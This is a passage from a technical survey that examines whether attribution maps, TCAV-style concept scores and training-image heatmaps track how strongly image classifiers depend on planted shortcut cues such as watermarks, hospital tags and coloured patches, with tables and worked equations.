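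A score can track dependence even if its range is narrow. Suppose a network that did not use the hull's colour still had a Grad-CAM share of 0.30 on the hull. The excess over this reference value would fall from 0.04 under ordinary training to 0.01 under DFR, roughly in line with the flip rate. But the excess would be 0.06 for JTT and 0.02 for subsampling, whose flip rates are nearly equal, and no other reference value would remove that gap. A network trained on hulls of random colour would have provided the true reference value, much as the balanced networks did for Achara and colleagues.

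The flip rate also measures only the effect of the hull's colour, while the attribution share covers everything in that region, including the hull's shape and markings. If a network stops using the colour but keeps using the shape, a steady share on the hull would be correct for the region but misleading about the colour. This problem arises for any cue that is a property of an object rather than a separate object like a watermark.

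RISE's constant share is weaker evidence than it seems, because RISE scores have no natural zero and the share matches the 12 percent of the image that the hull covers. The raw scores might still have followed the flip rate to some extent.

The comparison covers a single shortcut, and its standard, the flip rate, is the researchers' own measure. However, worst-group accuracy supports it, nearly doubling from the first row of the table to the last, and the shares don't follow that closely either. The images also weren't strictly the same for every network, because Mohammad and Younis used 120 that the network in question classified correctly. They could not have run the same comparison on natural ships without planted cues, because five of the six alternative training methods there left the hull's share of influence within 0.022 of its value under ordinary training, and the researchers estimate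 that they could detect only changes of about 0.04 or more. The sixth method, which put ships on new backgrounds, raised the share by 0.07.

### Hospital tags and false alarms

False alarms also occurred in an earlier experiment with medical images. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. They linked one class in each task to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

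To check that a network used such a signal, they defined a spurious score. They took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the linked class $j$, added the signal, and counted how many the network then assigned to $j$:

$$\mathrm{SC}_j = P\big(\hat y(x_{\text{with signal}}) = j \,\big|\, \hat y(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. This is a flip rate towards a particular class. They called a network "spurious" if the score was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every class and every signal. The experiment therefore has two well-separated levels of dependence, which is enough to test detection but not graded tracking.

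The experiments compare attribution maps using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. One measure compares a spurious network's map with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of spurious and normal networks on clean images, to simulate a developer who doesn't know about the signal. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps on images that contain the signal. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map, which it should not resemble.

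With the hospital tag results, we can directly compare the spurious and normal networks on the same kind of image. Each cell lists the spurious network's similarity to the ideal map first, then the normal network's. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.61 |
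| Knee arthritis | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The spurious network's map was closer to the ideal in eleven of the twelve cases, but often only slightly. Guided Backpropagation had the highest similarity for both kinds of network, so choosing a method by how well it highlights a known shortcut would favour the one most likely to raise a false alarm. When the signal was a blurred background, the spurious networks' similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods.

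The other two measures suggest that the tag itself is a cause of high scores. The gradient maps of spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.37 on clean bone-age images and 0.51 on tagged ones. Adding the tag made the maps more alike in eleven of the twelve combinations of method and task, even though the spurious network's decisions depended on the tag almost completely and the normal network's hardly did. This agrees with what Clark and colleagues later found.

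These figures are hard to interpret exactly for two reasons. First, the similarity index covers the whole picture, and most of an ideal map is blank, so a map that is dark nearly everywhere can resemble it without highlighting the tag. Second, a normal network may still respond to the tag. With five classes, scores just under 0.1 for each class would still allow the tag to change up to 40 percent of predictions. The true rate was probably far lower, but some of what counts as a false alarm may again be a correct response to an unfamiliar mark.

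Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps give no useful warning when the developer has only clean images. Spurious and normal networks do produce different maps on clean images by the paper's own standard, which counts a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. But that difference would give a developer no reason to suspect a hospital tag. Two normal networks from different training runs might also differ as much, and the measure doesn't include that comparison.

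### A positive result on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, adding an artefact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent of the positive training images and none of the negative ones. The artefact was a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines or a dark area across the lower part of the image.

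The study tested five methods on a ResNet-50: Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, a version of SHAP that hides whole patches, and Gifsplanation, which alters the X-ray to change the prediction. It also tested Attri-Net, a classifier with a built-in explanation. Attri-Net generates a map for each disease, then predicts the disease from that map alone with logistic regression.

Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the fraction of the artefact's pixels that are among the 10 percent with the highest scores. They also correlated the maps of each image with and without the artefact, since a map should change when the prediction does. SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the behaviour they wanted on both measures. SHAP worked very well on tags but poorly on the bright lines, probably because its patches can cover a small tag completely but don't fit thin lines. Guided Backpropagation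 had similar sensitivity whether or not the artefact had been in the training data. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an ordinary network, and Attri-Net had the best overall balance.

Sun and colleagues scored only images whose predicted class changed with the artefact, up to 100 per test. This guarantees that the artefact affected the decision, which Clark and colleagues' design does not. But it undermines the comparison between levels of contamination. They expected an ideal method to have a sensitivity of 0 when no training image had the artefact. Yet even at that level, they scored only images whose prediction changed when the artefact was added, so it deserved a high score there too. By this criterion, every scored prediction depends on the artefact at every level, so a flat curve like Guided Backpropagation's could be correct.

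A rising curve could still be right if the artefact changed the predicted probability more in the contaminated classifiers, but the paper reports no such changes. At 100 percent contamination, some results are missing because no prediction flipped. This is surprising, because the artefact perfectly predicted the label and classification was almost perfect. The artefact may have changed how the classifier ranked the images without moving any across the decision threshold. In any case, the flip criterion could not measure dependence at the level where the cue was strongest.

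A later version of the work, *Attri-Net* (2024), compares how strongly two models depend on a cue, as well as detecting the cue. The researchers added a text tag to X-rays with an enlarged heart, and could read the tag in the map that summarises what Attri-Net had learned about the disease. They trained a second model with extra guidance and inferred from its map that it "was less dependent on the spurious signal". This assumes that a less visible tag means less dependence, but the comparison across ship classifiers gives reason to doubt that.

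### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because two different methods share the name SHAP. The SHAP that did well on chest X-rays hides patches of the image and measures the effect, so for a tag that fits inside one patch it is close to a direct intervention. The Gradient SHAP that failed on cats and dogs uses gradients and a baseline of zeros, so it has the same problem that the reversed colour code exposed. Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Clark and colleagues tested a method that hides patches. The studies agree much more closely on gradient-based methods, which Sun and colleagues also found performed poorly.

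The two measures also count scores differently. Confounder sensitivity depends only on whether the artefact's pixels are among the top tenth, so a small tag can score 1 however much of the total attribution lies elsewhere. An attribution share also counts the weak scores in the rest of the image. If a network came to rely half as much on a tag that remained the strongest single feature, its sensitivity would stay at 1. Confounder sensitivity is therefore a lenient test of detection, and it is nearly useless for tracking dependence once the tag's pixels are in the top tenth.

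The studies also covered different ranges of dependence. Sun and colleagues' clearest contrast is between classifiers that had seen the artefact in training and those that had not. The least dependent ship classifiers still changed their answer on 12 percent of images, so a method that only detects whether a shortcut is present would mark all five. SHAP's good results on tags are therefore compatible with the flat shares on ship hulls. Nobody has yet run the patch-hiding version of SHAP on a series of networks like the ship classifiers to see whether its scores fall with the flip rate.

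## Concept scores and training-example scores

Some cues, such as the lightness of a photograph, aren't located in any particular part of the picture, so they have no attribution share. Concept scores avoid this problem by giving one number to a property that a person has named, such as "striped". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, the best-known method. TCAV scores followed the accuracy drops in Yang and Kim's dog experiment.

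### How TCAV works

To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output, an engineer records the activations at one layer for striped pictures and for random pictures, then fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

For each zebra picture $x$, TCAV takes the derivative of the zebra output along this direction:

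$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the activations at the layer and $h$ for the rest of the network. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Any collection of pictures yields a vector, which may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5, the value they expect when a concept has no influence.

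### Why the score can stay at 1

Suppose the zebra output includes a term $2s$, where $s$ is the position along the striped direction, and retraining shrinks this term to $0.2s$. A push towards "striped" now has a tenth of its former effect, but the derivative is still positive on every picture, so the score is 1 both before and after. Kim and colleagues note that the score uses only the sign of the derivative and that one could use its size instead.

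The score lies between 0 and 1 only when the derivative is positive for some pictures but not others. If the derivatives across a class follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$, the score is $\Phi(m/d)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. This is 0.5 when $m = 0$, 0.84 when $m = d$, 0.98 when $m = 2d$ and 0.999 when $m = 3d$. TCAV may therefore rank concepts that a network uses weakly, but it can hardly separate those the network uses heavily.

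Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, ran into this ceiling with the "basketball" class of an ImageNet classifier. The ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey all had a TCAV score of 1. Their own method keeps the size of the effect by applying Integrated Gradients along the concept direction. With one choice of baseline it reduces to

$$h(a) - h(a - \lambda v),$$

the drop in output when someone moves the activations $a$ back along the direction by a distance $\lambda$. This is an intervention inside the network. It put the ball first, then the hoop, then the floor and the jersey. That order is plausible, since many of the basketball pictures show only a ball, but Schrouff and colleagues did not remove balls or hoops from pictures to check it.

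Their score also depends on how well the linear classifier finds the concept's direction. In a test with synthetic images, they cut the number of concept pictures per activation from 30 to 0.1, and the gap between the scores of a relevant and an irrelevant concept shrank from 45 to 15 percent, although the networks were the same. A wider layer has more activations, so the same set of pictures provides fewer per activation. Comparing scores between two networks with layers of different widths could therefore easily mislead.

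Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *$\alpha$-TCAV*, work out what this sampling error does to the sign count. For a single picture, they model the measured derivative as a true value $\mu$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of example pictures behind the vector. The expected score is then

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{N}\,\mu/\sigma\big).$$

With $\mu/\sigma = 0.10$ and 100 example pictures, this is 0.84. A network with half the sensitivity gets the same 0.84 if the engineer collects 400 pictures. As $N$ grows, the score for any positive effect approaches 1, however small the effect is. The score for an effect of exactly zero never settles, because noise determines the sign each time. Schrouff and colleagues saw scores for irrelevant concepts jump between 0 and 1 when they refitted the vector.

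Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function of the derivative, so values near zero count as about one half. With the setting they consider most principled, the result for each picture is the probability that the true derivative is positive. This smoothing makes the scores of borderline concepts much less erratic. But the scores measure confidence that the concept has an effect in a given direction, and with enough example pictures that confidence approaches 1 even for a tiny effect.

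### Whether the direction is the right one

A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates striped from random pictures, which is not always the direction in which stripes move the activations. Suppose one neuron, $a_1$, responds to stripes and brightness, and another, $a_2$, responds to brightness alone. The classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the brightness, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. If the zebra output is $a_1 + 2a_2$, the derivative along this direction is negative and the TCAV score is 0. Yet adding stripes to a picture raises the output, because it raises $a_1$ and leaves $a_2$ unchanged. The second neuron is a suppressor, like the noise feature in the earlier example, but inside the network.

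The difference between the average activations of the two sets of pictures gives the direction $(1, 0)$ instead, and a score of 1. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) compares classifier directions with such "pattern" directions on networks whose only valid features were the concepts, so a score far from 0.5 was correct. For two of the networks, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern directions gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the classifier directions gave scores closer to 0.5. The test covers only complete dependence, where saturation is not a problem.

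*Cause and Effect* (2021) reports a more puzzling case, with a network trained on captioned pictures. No dog picture in the training data had the caption "cat", but the derivative of the dog output along the "cat" caption direction was positive on every sample. The absence of this combination from the training data doesn't show how the network would respond to it, so the positive derivatives are not necessarily an error in TCAV, though they look like one. Only swapping captions on the test pictures would show the network's response.

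### Captions with varying noise

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. At zero noise, the word always named the class. At a noise level of 0.3, each picture had a 30 percent chance of getting a random word instead. The researchers trained four networks at different noise levels and fitted two kinds of concept vector, one from pictures of the class and one from captions with the surrounding image scrambled.

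Kim and colleagues approximated the ground truth by measuring accuracy on pictures without captions, where a network that relies on the caption should do badly. For cabs, accuracy and the TCAV score for the image concept stayed high at every noise level. For cucumbers, both rose with the noise. They conclude that TCAV closely matches the ground truth.

The cucumber series is evidence that the score can rank networks by their dependence on a cue, since the score moved with a measure of behaviour. But the series has only four networks, and four values in random order would match the expected order one time in 24. The scores and accuracies appear only in a plot, with no reported correlation and no repeated training runs. Accuracy without captions can also miss dependence on them, because a network could recognise every cab without a caption and still answer "cucumber" whenever that word appears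 under a cab. Putting wrong captions on the test pictures and counting how often the answer changed would have measured this dependence directly.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) compares TCAV scores with the true effect of changing the concept. The classifiers label pictures of coloured bars by the bar's orientation, and the cue is its colour. In one dataset, 60 percent of horizontal bars and 40 percent of vertical bars were red. For the classifier trained on it, the true effect of colour was 0.00, but the TCAV score was 0.76. In another dataset, 99 percent of horizontal bars and 1 percent of vertical bars were red. There the true effect was 0.58 out of a possible 1, and the TCAV score was 1.00.

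TCAV ranks these two classifiers correctly, but an engineer who had only the first would conclude that it uses colour. The significance test may not help, because Schrouff and colleagues found the same kind of false alarm in a classifier of bar orientation that made no errors on its test set. Colour was unrelated to the label but came out as significant in two of the three layers. The network still encoded colour in its activations, and a derivative along that direction can have a consistent sign even when it is close to zero.

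### Hiding the concept

*Hide and Seek* proposes a method that needs no access to the network's activations. Given a phrase such as "a photo of a person smiling", the method finds the 50 pictures that fit it best using SigLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a shared space. SigLIP then compares the phrase with each patch of a picture, and the method hides the closest-matching patches, about 7 percent of the total. The method tries seven ways of filling the gap, including blur, black and noise, and keeps the one that best removes the concept, as measured by SigLIP. The score for one picture is the drop in the predicted probability of the class.

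For a single picture, this is a measurement of dependence, subject to the usual doubts about the filling. The overall score is something else, because the method divides the average drop by its standard deviation across pictures:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean}\,[M(x) - M(\tilde x)]}{\text{s.d.}\,[M(x) - M(\tilde x)]},$$

where $\tilde x$ is the picture with the concept hidden and $M$ is the predicted probability. The purpose is to mark down concepts that SigLIP locates poorly. But a concept whose removal costs 0.02, give or take 0.01, gets a score of 2, and one whose removal costs 0.30, give or take 0.30, gets a score of 1. If every drop doubles, the score stays the same.

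To test whether concept scores follow a network's use of real concepts, the researchers added a solid block of colour at a fixed position in the training pictures, with one colour per class. They trained eleven classifiers on each of two datasets, CelebA (faces) and COCO-Stuff (everyday scenes), varying the proportion of pictures with a block from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. As blocks became more common, the classifiers did worse on clean pictures than on pictures with blocks. The researchers averaged the absolute scores of 26 real concepts for CelebA and 103 for COCO-Stuff, expecting this average to fall as blocks became more common.

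They compared their method with TCAV and with three versions of a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which trains a simple model to imitate the classifier from concepts alone and uses that model's weights as the scores. The versions differ in the network that recognises the concepts. A good method should have a strong positive correlation.

| Method | COCO-Stuff | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.82 | 0.85 |
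| TCAV | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| Concept bottleneck (ResNet-18) | −0.28 | −0.84 |
| Concept bottleneck (CLIP) | −0.62 | 0.71 |
| Concept bottleneck (SigLIP) | −0.63 | 0.66 |

The paper's main text describes these figures as correlations with accuracy on clean pictures over four shortcut rates, but the table's caption describes them as correlations with the accuracy gap between clean pictures and pictures with blocks, over eleven rates. The published p-values show that eleven is correct. A correlation of 0.27 has a p-value of 0.42 with eleven points, as the paper reports, but about 0.73 with four. It is unclear which accuracy measure the researchers used, but both should fall as the model relies more on the shortcut.

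Only Hide and Seek's result is strong and has the expected sign on both datasets. However, its developers ran the test, and the measure they tested it against suits their method. A classifier that no longer uses faces will do badly on clean faces, and for the same reason its output will hardly change when a smile is hidden. The correlation is therefore between two measures of behaviour. It is a useful check that the hiding works, but it would be more impressive for a score computed from gradients.

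The correlation also doesn't show how well the score distinguishes intermediate levels. In the CelebA series, accuracy on clean pictures had collapsed by the time every training picture had a block. If most of the drop in accuracy comes at the last step, a score that is pure noise at the first ten rates and five standard deviations lower at the eleventh would have a correlation of about 0.8. Because the test averages over all the concepts, it also doesn't show whether any single concept has the right score.

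TCAV may have been at a disadvantage in this test because its neutral value is 0.5, and a score of 0 indicates as consistent an influence as a score of 1. If half the concepts score 0 and half score 1, the average is 0.5, the same as if none of them influenced the network. The researchers do not mention measuring distances from 0.5. If they didn't, even a perfect TCAV could have failed.

Two of the three concept bottleneck versions change sign between datasets, and the ResNet-18 version is negative on both. On CelebA, its scores rose sharply at a shortcut rate of 100 percent, when the classifier had stopped using real concepts. The researchers explain that the stand-in produces arbitrarily large weights when it has little left to approximate. An engineer who read those weights as a measure of dependence would therefore conclude the opposite of what is true.

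### Concept scores as the yardstick

The block experiment follows an earlier one in *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024). DPA measures bias amplification, or how much more closely a model's predictions are tied to an attribute such as gender than the true labels are. The paper did not evaluate concept scores. Tokas and colleagues used equal numbers of pictures of men and women with and without sinks, and altered one pixel in some of them. They altered more pictures of men than of women among those with sinks, and more of women than of men among those without.

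They used four levels of imbalance, which may be the "four rates" in *Hide and Seek*. The classifier's advantage on test pictures with altered pixels grew from 16 percentage points at the weakest level to 21 at the strongest, and DPA rose from 0.083 to 0.138. With 1,152 test pictures, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the overall trend is more certain than the differences between neighbouring levels.

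Elsewhere in the paper, Tokas and colleagues ranked nine image classifiers by how sensitive their activity predictions ("cooking", "repairing") were to a gender concept vector. They assumed this ranking was the true order of bias, which is the assumption the block experiment was later meant to test, and checked which bias metric reproduced it. DPA matched the order exactly on gender-balanced data and swapped one neighbouring pair on unbalanced data.

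This agreement is also evidence for concept sensitivity, because DPA uses only the models' predictions and no gradients, and two such different measures are unlikely to agree on nine models by chance. However, some models next to each other in the ranking have nearly equal DPA values. On the balanced data, two of the values are 0.282 and 0.285, where the highest is 0.341, and the paper gives no error bars. DPA is also a measure of association. If women in the pictures wear hairnets more often and the model uses the hairnets, its predictions will correlate with gender even if changing gender alone would not change them.

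### Scoring the pixels of training images

All the methods so far look for a cue in the pictures the network is classifying. But a cue can also cause an error by being absent. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the corner of the sheep pictures in a training set of sheep and cows. The network learned to associate the red square with sheep, and it often classified sheep without one as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which would lead an engineer to suspect that something about the animal caused the error.

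Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that matches its baseline, however strongly the model depends on that feature. It can therefore miss an absent square, just as it misses a black watermark under a black baseline. Other methods may highlight the empty corner, as Zhou and colleagues' point about missing watermarks implies, but a reader can't tell from an empty corner what should have been there.

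Bacha and George look for the square where the network learned it. Their method first finds influential training images by comparing two gradients with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$, one for the loss on the test image and one for the loss on a training image:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big).$$

If the gradients point the same way, a training step on the training image also improves the prediction on the test image, and if they point in opposite directions, the step makes it worse. The method then differentiates $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels, which gives a heatmap over that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with a red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

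To check that these heatmaps find pixels that matter for learning, Bacha and George kept only the highest-scoring tenth of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the network for one more step on the result. Over 1,000 pairs of images, the loss on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random tenth. This difference is well outside sampling error, but the difference when they kept 70 percent of the pixels is not.

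A bright square in such a heatmap does not by itself show how strongly the model depends on it. In a linear model with two classes, the parameter gradient for an image is its pixel values times a single number. The size of the cosine between two images' gradients therefore depends only on the images, not on the weights, so the square would look the same whether or not the model used it. In a deep network, the gradients also depend on features the network has learned, so the heatmaps can reflect what it uses, but not necessarily in proportion.

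Bacha and George also ran a graded test with dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. They increased the share of training dogs with a coloured patch from 0 to 100 percent in 17 steps, and trained a small network at each step. The test images were ships with the patch, a combination that never occurred in training. At each step they took five of these ships, found the ten training images that most opposed the correct answer for each, and calculated how many of the top tenth of the pixels lay inside the patch.

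As more dogs had the patch, the networks misclassified more of the patched ships, and a growing fraction of the top pixels lay in the patch. That fits the idea that attribution scores rise with dependence on a cue, but the result appears only as a plot, with five ships per network. Accuracy on patched ships fell early, while accuracy on dogs without the patch stayed high until nearly all the training dogs had one, so no single attribution curve could match both measures of dependence. The test ships had the patch, so the experiment does not cover the case of the sheep, where the cue was missing.

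The training images are a bigger problem. At 0 percent, no dog has a patch for the heatmap to highlight, and at 5 percent only one in twenty does. The fraction of top pixels inside the patch could rise just because more of the influential images have one, even if the heatmaps responded only to its colour and sharp edges. Computing the heatmaps for all 17 networks on one fixed set of patched dogs would have shown whether the fraction rises for this reason or because the networks depend more on the patch.

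## Ranking several cues within one model

A model often has several usable cues at once. A photograph of a car may also show a city street and a fire hydrant, and a classifier may use all three to name the type of car. To fix the worst shortcut first, an engineer needs to know which cue the model depends on most. Ranking cues is harder than ranking models by their dependence on the same cue, because a watermark and a background differ in size, shape and contrast, and any of these differences can change how the cues rank.

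### Three meanings of "dominates"

A cue may dominate because changing it has the largest average effect on the output, because it is enough on its own to set the class, or because the model follows it when cues point to different classes. In the simplest model, the same cue dominates in all three senses. Let $a$ and $b$ be $1$ or $-1$, depending on which of two classes each cue points to, and let the sign of

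$$f = s_A\,a + s_B\,b$$

decide the class. If $s_A > s_B > 0$, reversing $a$ changes the output more than reversing $b$, and the class always follows $a$.

The three meanings diverge when there are more classes. In the ship classifier, the hull had 46 percent of the measured influence, but when the hull and superstructure came from different types of ship, the classifier named the hull's type only 4.8 percent of the time. In another 22 percent of these cases, Mohammad and Younis found, it named a third type. A mismatched hull often causes an error, but seldom makes the classifier name the hull's own type. The hull still has some influence in that direction, since errors spread evenly over the 25 wrong types would give each about 1 percent, well below 4.8.

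Even the average effect depends on how much changes at once. The hull's 46 percent share comes from swapping the ship's six parts one at a time, in every combination of the others. Mohammad and Younis also swapped whole components in 400 pairs of ships. Replacing the hull changed the classification in 34 percent of cases and replacing the superstructure changed it in 61 percent, which would put the hull's share at about 36 percent. The comparable figure for single parts is 45 percent. Neither of these two figures is corrected for editing traces.

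A watermark in ImageNet has a similarly mixed effect. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many training pictures of cartons have Chinese characters across the centre, and heatmaps of a ResNet-50 highlighted them. When they put a similar transparent watermark on every validation picture, the network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. The average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so much of the drop probably came from pictures misclassified as something other than a carton. On the carton pictures, accuracy rose by 40 points. The watermark strongly supports one class and mostly disrupts recognition of the rest, so its rank among the network's cues depends on which effect one counts.

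### Total or mean

Adding up each cue's pixel scores can give a different ranking from averaging them. Suppose cue A covers 400 pixels with a score of 0.01 each, and cue B covers 25 pixels with a score of 0.08 each. Cue A has the higher total (4 versus 2), but cue B has the higher mean (0.08 versus 0.01).

If the model is additive and the scores are complete, the total ranks the cues correctly and the mean does not, because resetting A to its baseline lowers the output by 4 and resetting B lowers it by 2. But absolute scores usually include some noise, which adds up over a large region. If pixels that the model ignores score 0.006 on average, subtracting this from each region's mean score leaves A with a total of $400 \times 0.004 = 1.6$ and B with $25 \times 0.074 = 1.85$, so B ranks first by total as well as by mean.

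*Learning to Detour* (2024) tries to reduce a classifier's use of backgrounds. It measures this use by the background's share of the total Integrated Gradients score. Backgrounds often cover more of a picture than the object does, so noise can make a classifier look more dependent on the background than it is.

The same difficulty arises with interventions. These are the corrected influences of the six ship parts:

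| | Forward | Middle | Aft | Sum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.045 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.165 | 0.048 |
| Superstructure | 0.043 | 0.107 | 0.040 | 0.190 | 0.043 |

The superstructure has more total influence than the hull only because of its middle section. At both ends of the ship, the hull has slightly more influence. The 95 percent interval for the hull's share of the total runs from 41 to 52 percent, so even the ranking by total is uncertain.

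### Predictiveness against ease of extraction

Which cue dominates depends on both cue strength and how easily a model can extract each cue. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separately varies these two properties, which it calls "predictivity" and "availability". In its synthetic data, a core feature $z_c$ predicts the label 90 percent of the time, and a shortcut feature $z_s$ is no more predictive. Hermann and colleagues make the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input.

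They then test the trained network on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features and calculate

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\Big(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\Big),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the network's decision. With decisions coded as 0 or 1, and a network that is right whenever the features agree, this simplifies to $2q - 1$, where $q$ is the fraction of conflicts in which the network follows the shortcut. It therefore measures dominance in the sense of winning conflicts. Because the two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier relies on the shortcut to some extent, so Hermann and colleagues subtract that classifier's reliance.

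When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one that was more available. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it.

Hermann and colleagues found the same with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. Making the circle larger increased a ResNet-18's preference for it. When the circle had four times the availability, the network preferred it even when it was less predictive than the square. A cue's size can therefore change how strongly the model depends on it, as well as its attribution score. Dividing the score by the cue's area corrects for noise, but may also remove a real difference in dependence.

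Predictivity can't separate two features that always agree in the training data. Suppose that the first shifts a network's activations by $u$ or $-u$, depending on the class, and the second by $v$ or $-v$. A linear classifier that points along the difference between the two class averages has weights proportional to $u+v$. If the first feature points to the positive class and the second to the negative, the output is proportional to

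$$(u+v)\cdot(u-v) = \|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2 .$$

Each feature has a strength, the squared length of its shift, and the stronger feature determines the output when the two conflict. Multiplying the weights by each shift gives attribution scores of $\|u\|^2 + u\cdot v$ and $\|v\|^2 + u\cdot v$, which rank the features correctly. Each score's share of the total is less reliable because it also depends on the overlap between the shifts, $u \cdot v$. With strengths of 9 and 4, the shares are 69 and 31 percent if the overlap is zero but 61 and 39 percent if it is 5, although the stronger feature prevails by the same margin in both cases. A network trained as a whole need not follow this rule, because training also changes the shifts.

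A measure of availability may also miss a cue entirely. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that, in a set of bird photographs with two shortcuts, its measure detected the shortcut that the network learned early but not the one it learned later.

### Removing one shortcut

The ranking of cues can also change when engineers remove one. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto urban or country backgrounds next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The model must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car in 95 percent of training pictures, independently of each other, so both mismatch in only 0.25 percent. For each cue, they report the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on pictures where only that cue mismatches.

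They conclude that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found an example on UrbanCars, where Just Train Twice, one of the training methods tested on the ships, closed the gap for the background but widened the gap for the object to 16.4 points.

But a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean greater reliance. In Alavi's linear model, the output is a sum in which each cue counts for or against the correct class according to its strength. Suppose the strengths are 2 for the car, 3 for the background and 2.5 for the object, and retraining removes only the background's weight.

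| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output when everything matches | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Output when only the object mismatches | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Effect of reversing the object | 5 | 5 |
| Object's attribution share | 33% | 56% |

The model now makes errors when the object mismatches, because the background no longer helps to outweigh it. The object's weight and raw attribution score are unchanged, but its share of the attribution rises, and reversing it now flips the decision. An engineer would conclude from the share or the flip rate, but not from the raw score, that the model had come to depend more on the object.

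Real networks behave much as this account predicts. Alavi planted four cues in pictures of cats and dogs and trained networks with every possible set of cues randomised. When the newly randomised cue had been pointing to the correct class and another cue still pointed to the wrong one, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Across all groups of pictures, 97.6 percent of the significant changes in accuracy went in the predicted direction. This supports the loss of a helpful cue as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out that networks also learn to use the remaining cues more.

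Cues may also interact in the other direction. *MiMu* (2025), a study of shortcuts in transformers, hypothesizes that a model relies less on a strong shortcut when a weak one is added.

### Ranking planted cues by editing them

The four cues in the cat and dog pictures were a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. The networks depended on them to different degrees, even though each cue matched the label in 95 percent of training pictures. Alavi changed each cue, measured the average change in the class scores, randomised the cue with the largest effect, retrained the network and repeated the process. This recovered all four cues in all five runs, and the order of recovery had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the cues' strength in the network.

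The flip rate was much less useful for finding cues. When Alavi added four more cues, changing any one of the eight rarely flipped a prediction, because the other seven still supported the original prediction. In three of five runs, a test based on flips found no shortcut at all, while a test based on class scores found all eight. This is the redundancy problem on a larger scale. If flips were used as the ground truth for judging attribution methods, a method that gave high scores to all eight cues would appear to be wrong about all eight.

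Measures that agree on the order can still disagree about the size of the difference. Alavi also pasted birds onto backgrounds that matched their type in 95 percent of training pictures, and added a watermark that did so in 90 percent. The background came first by every measure:

| Measure | Background | Watermark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of a match in training | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Measured strength in the network | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
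| Loss of accuracy when only this cue mismatches (points) | 7.0 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

An attribution method could rank these two cues correctly, but no pair of scores could match all three ratios.

### Agreement with masking

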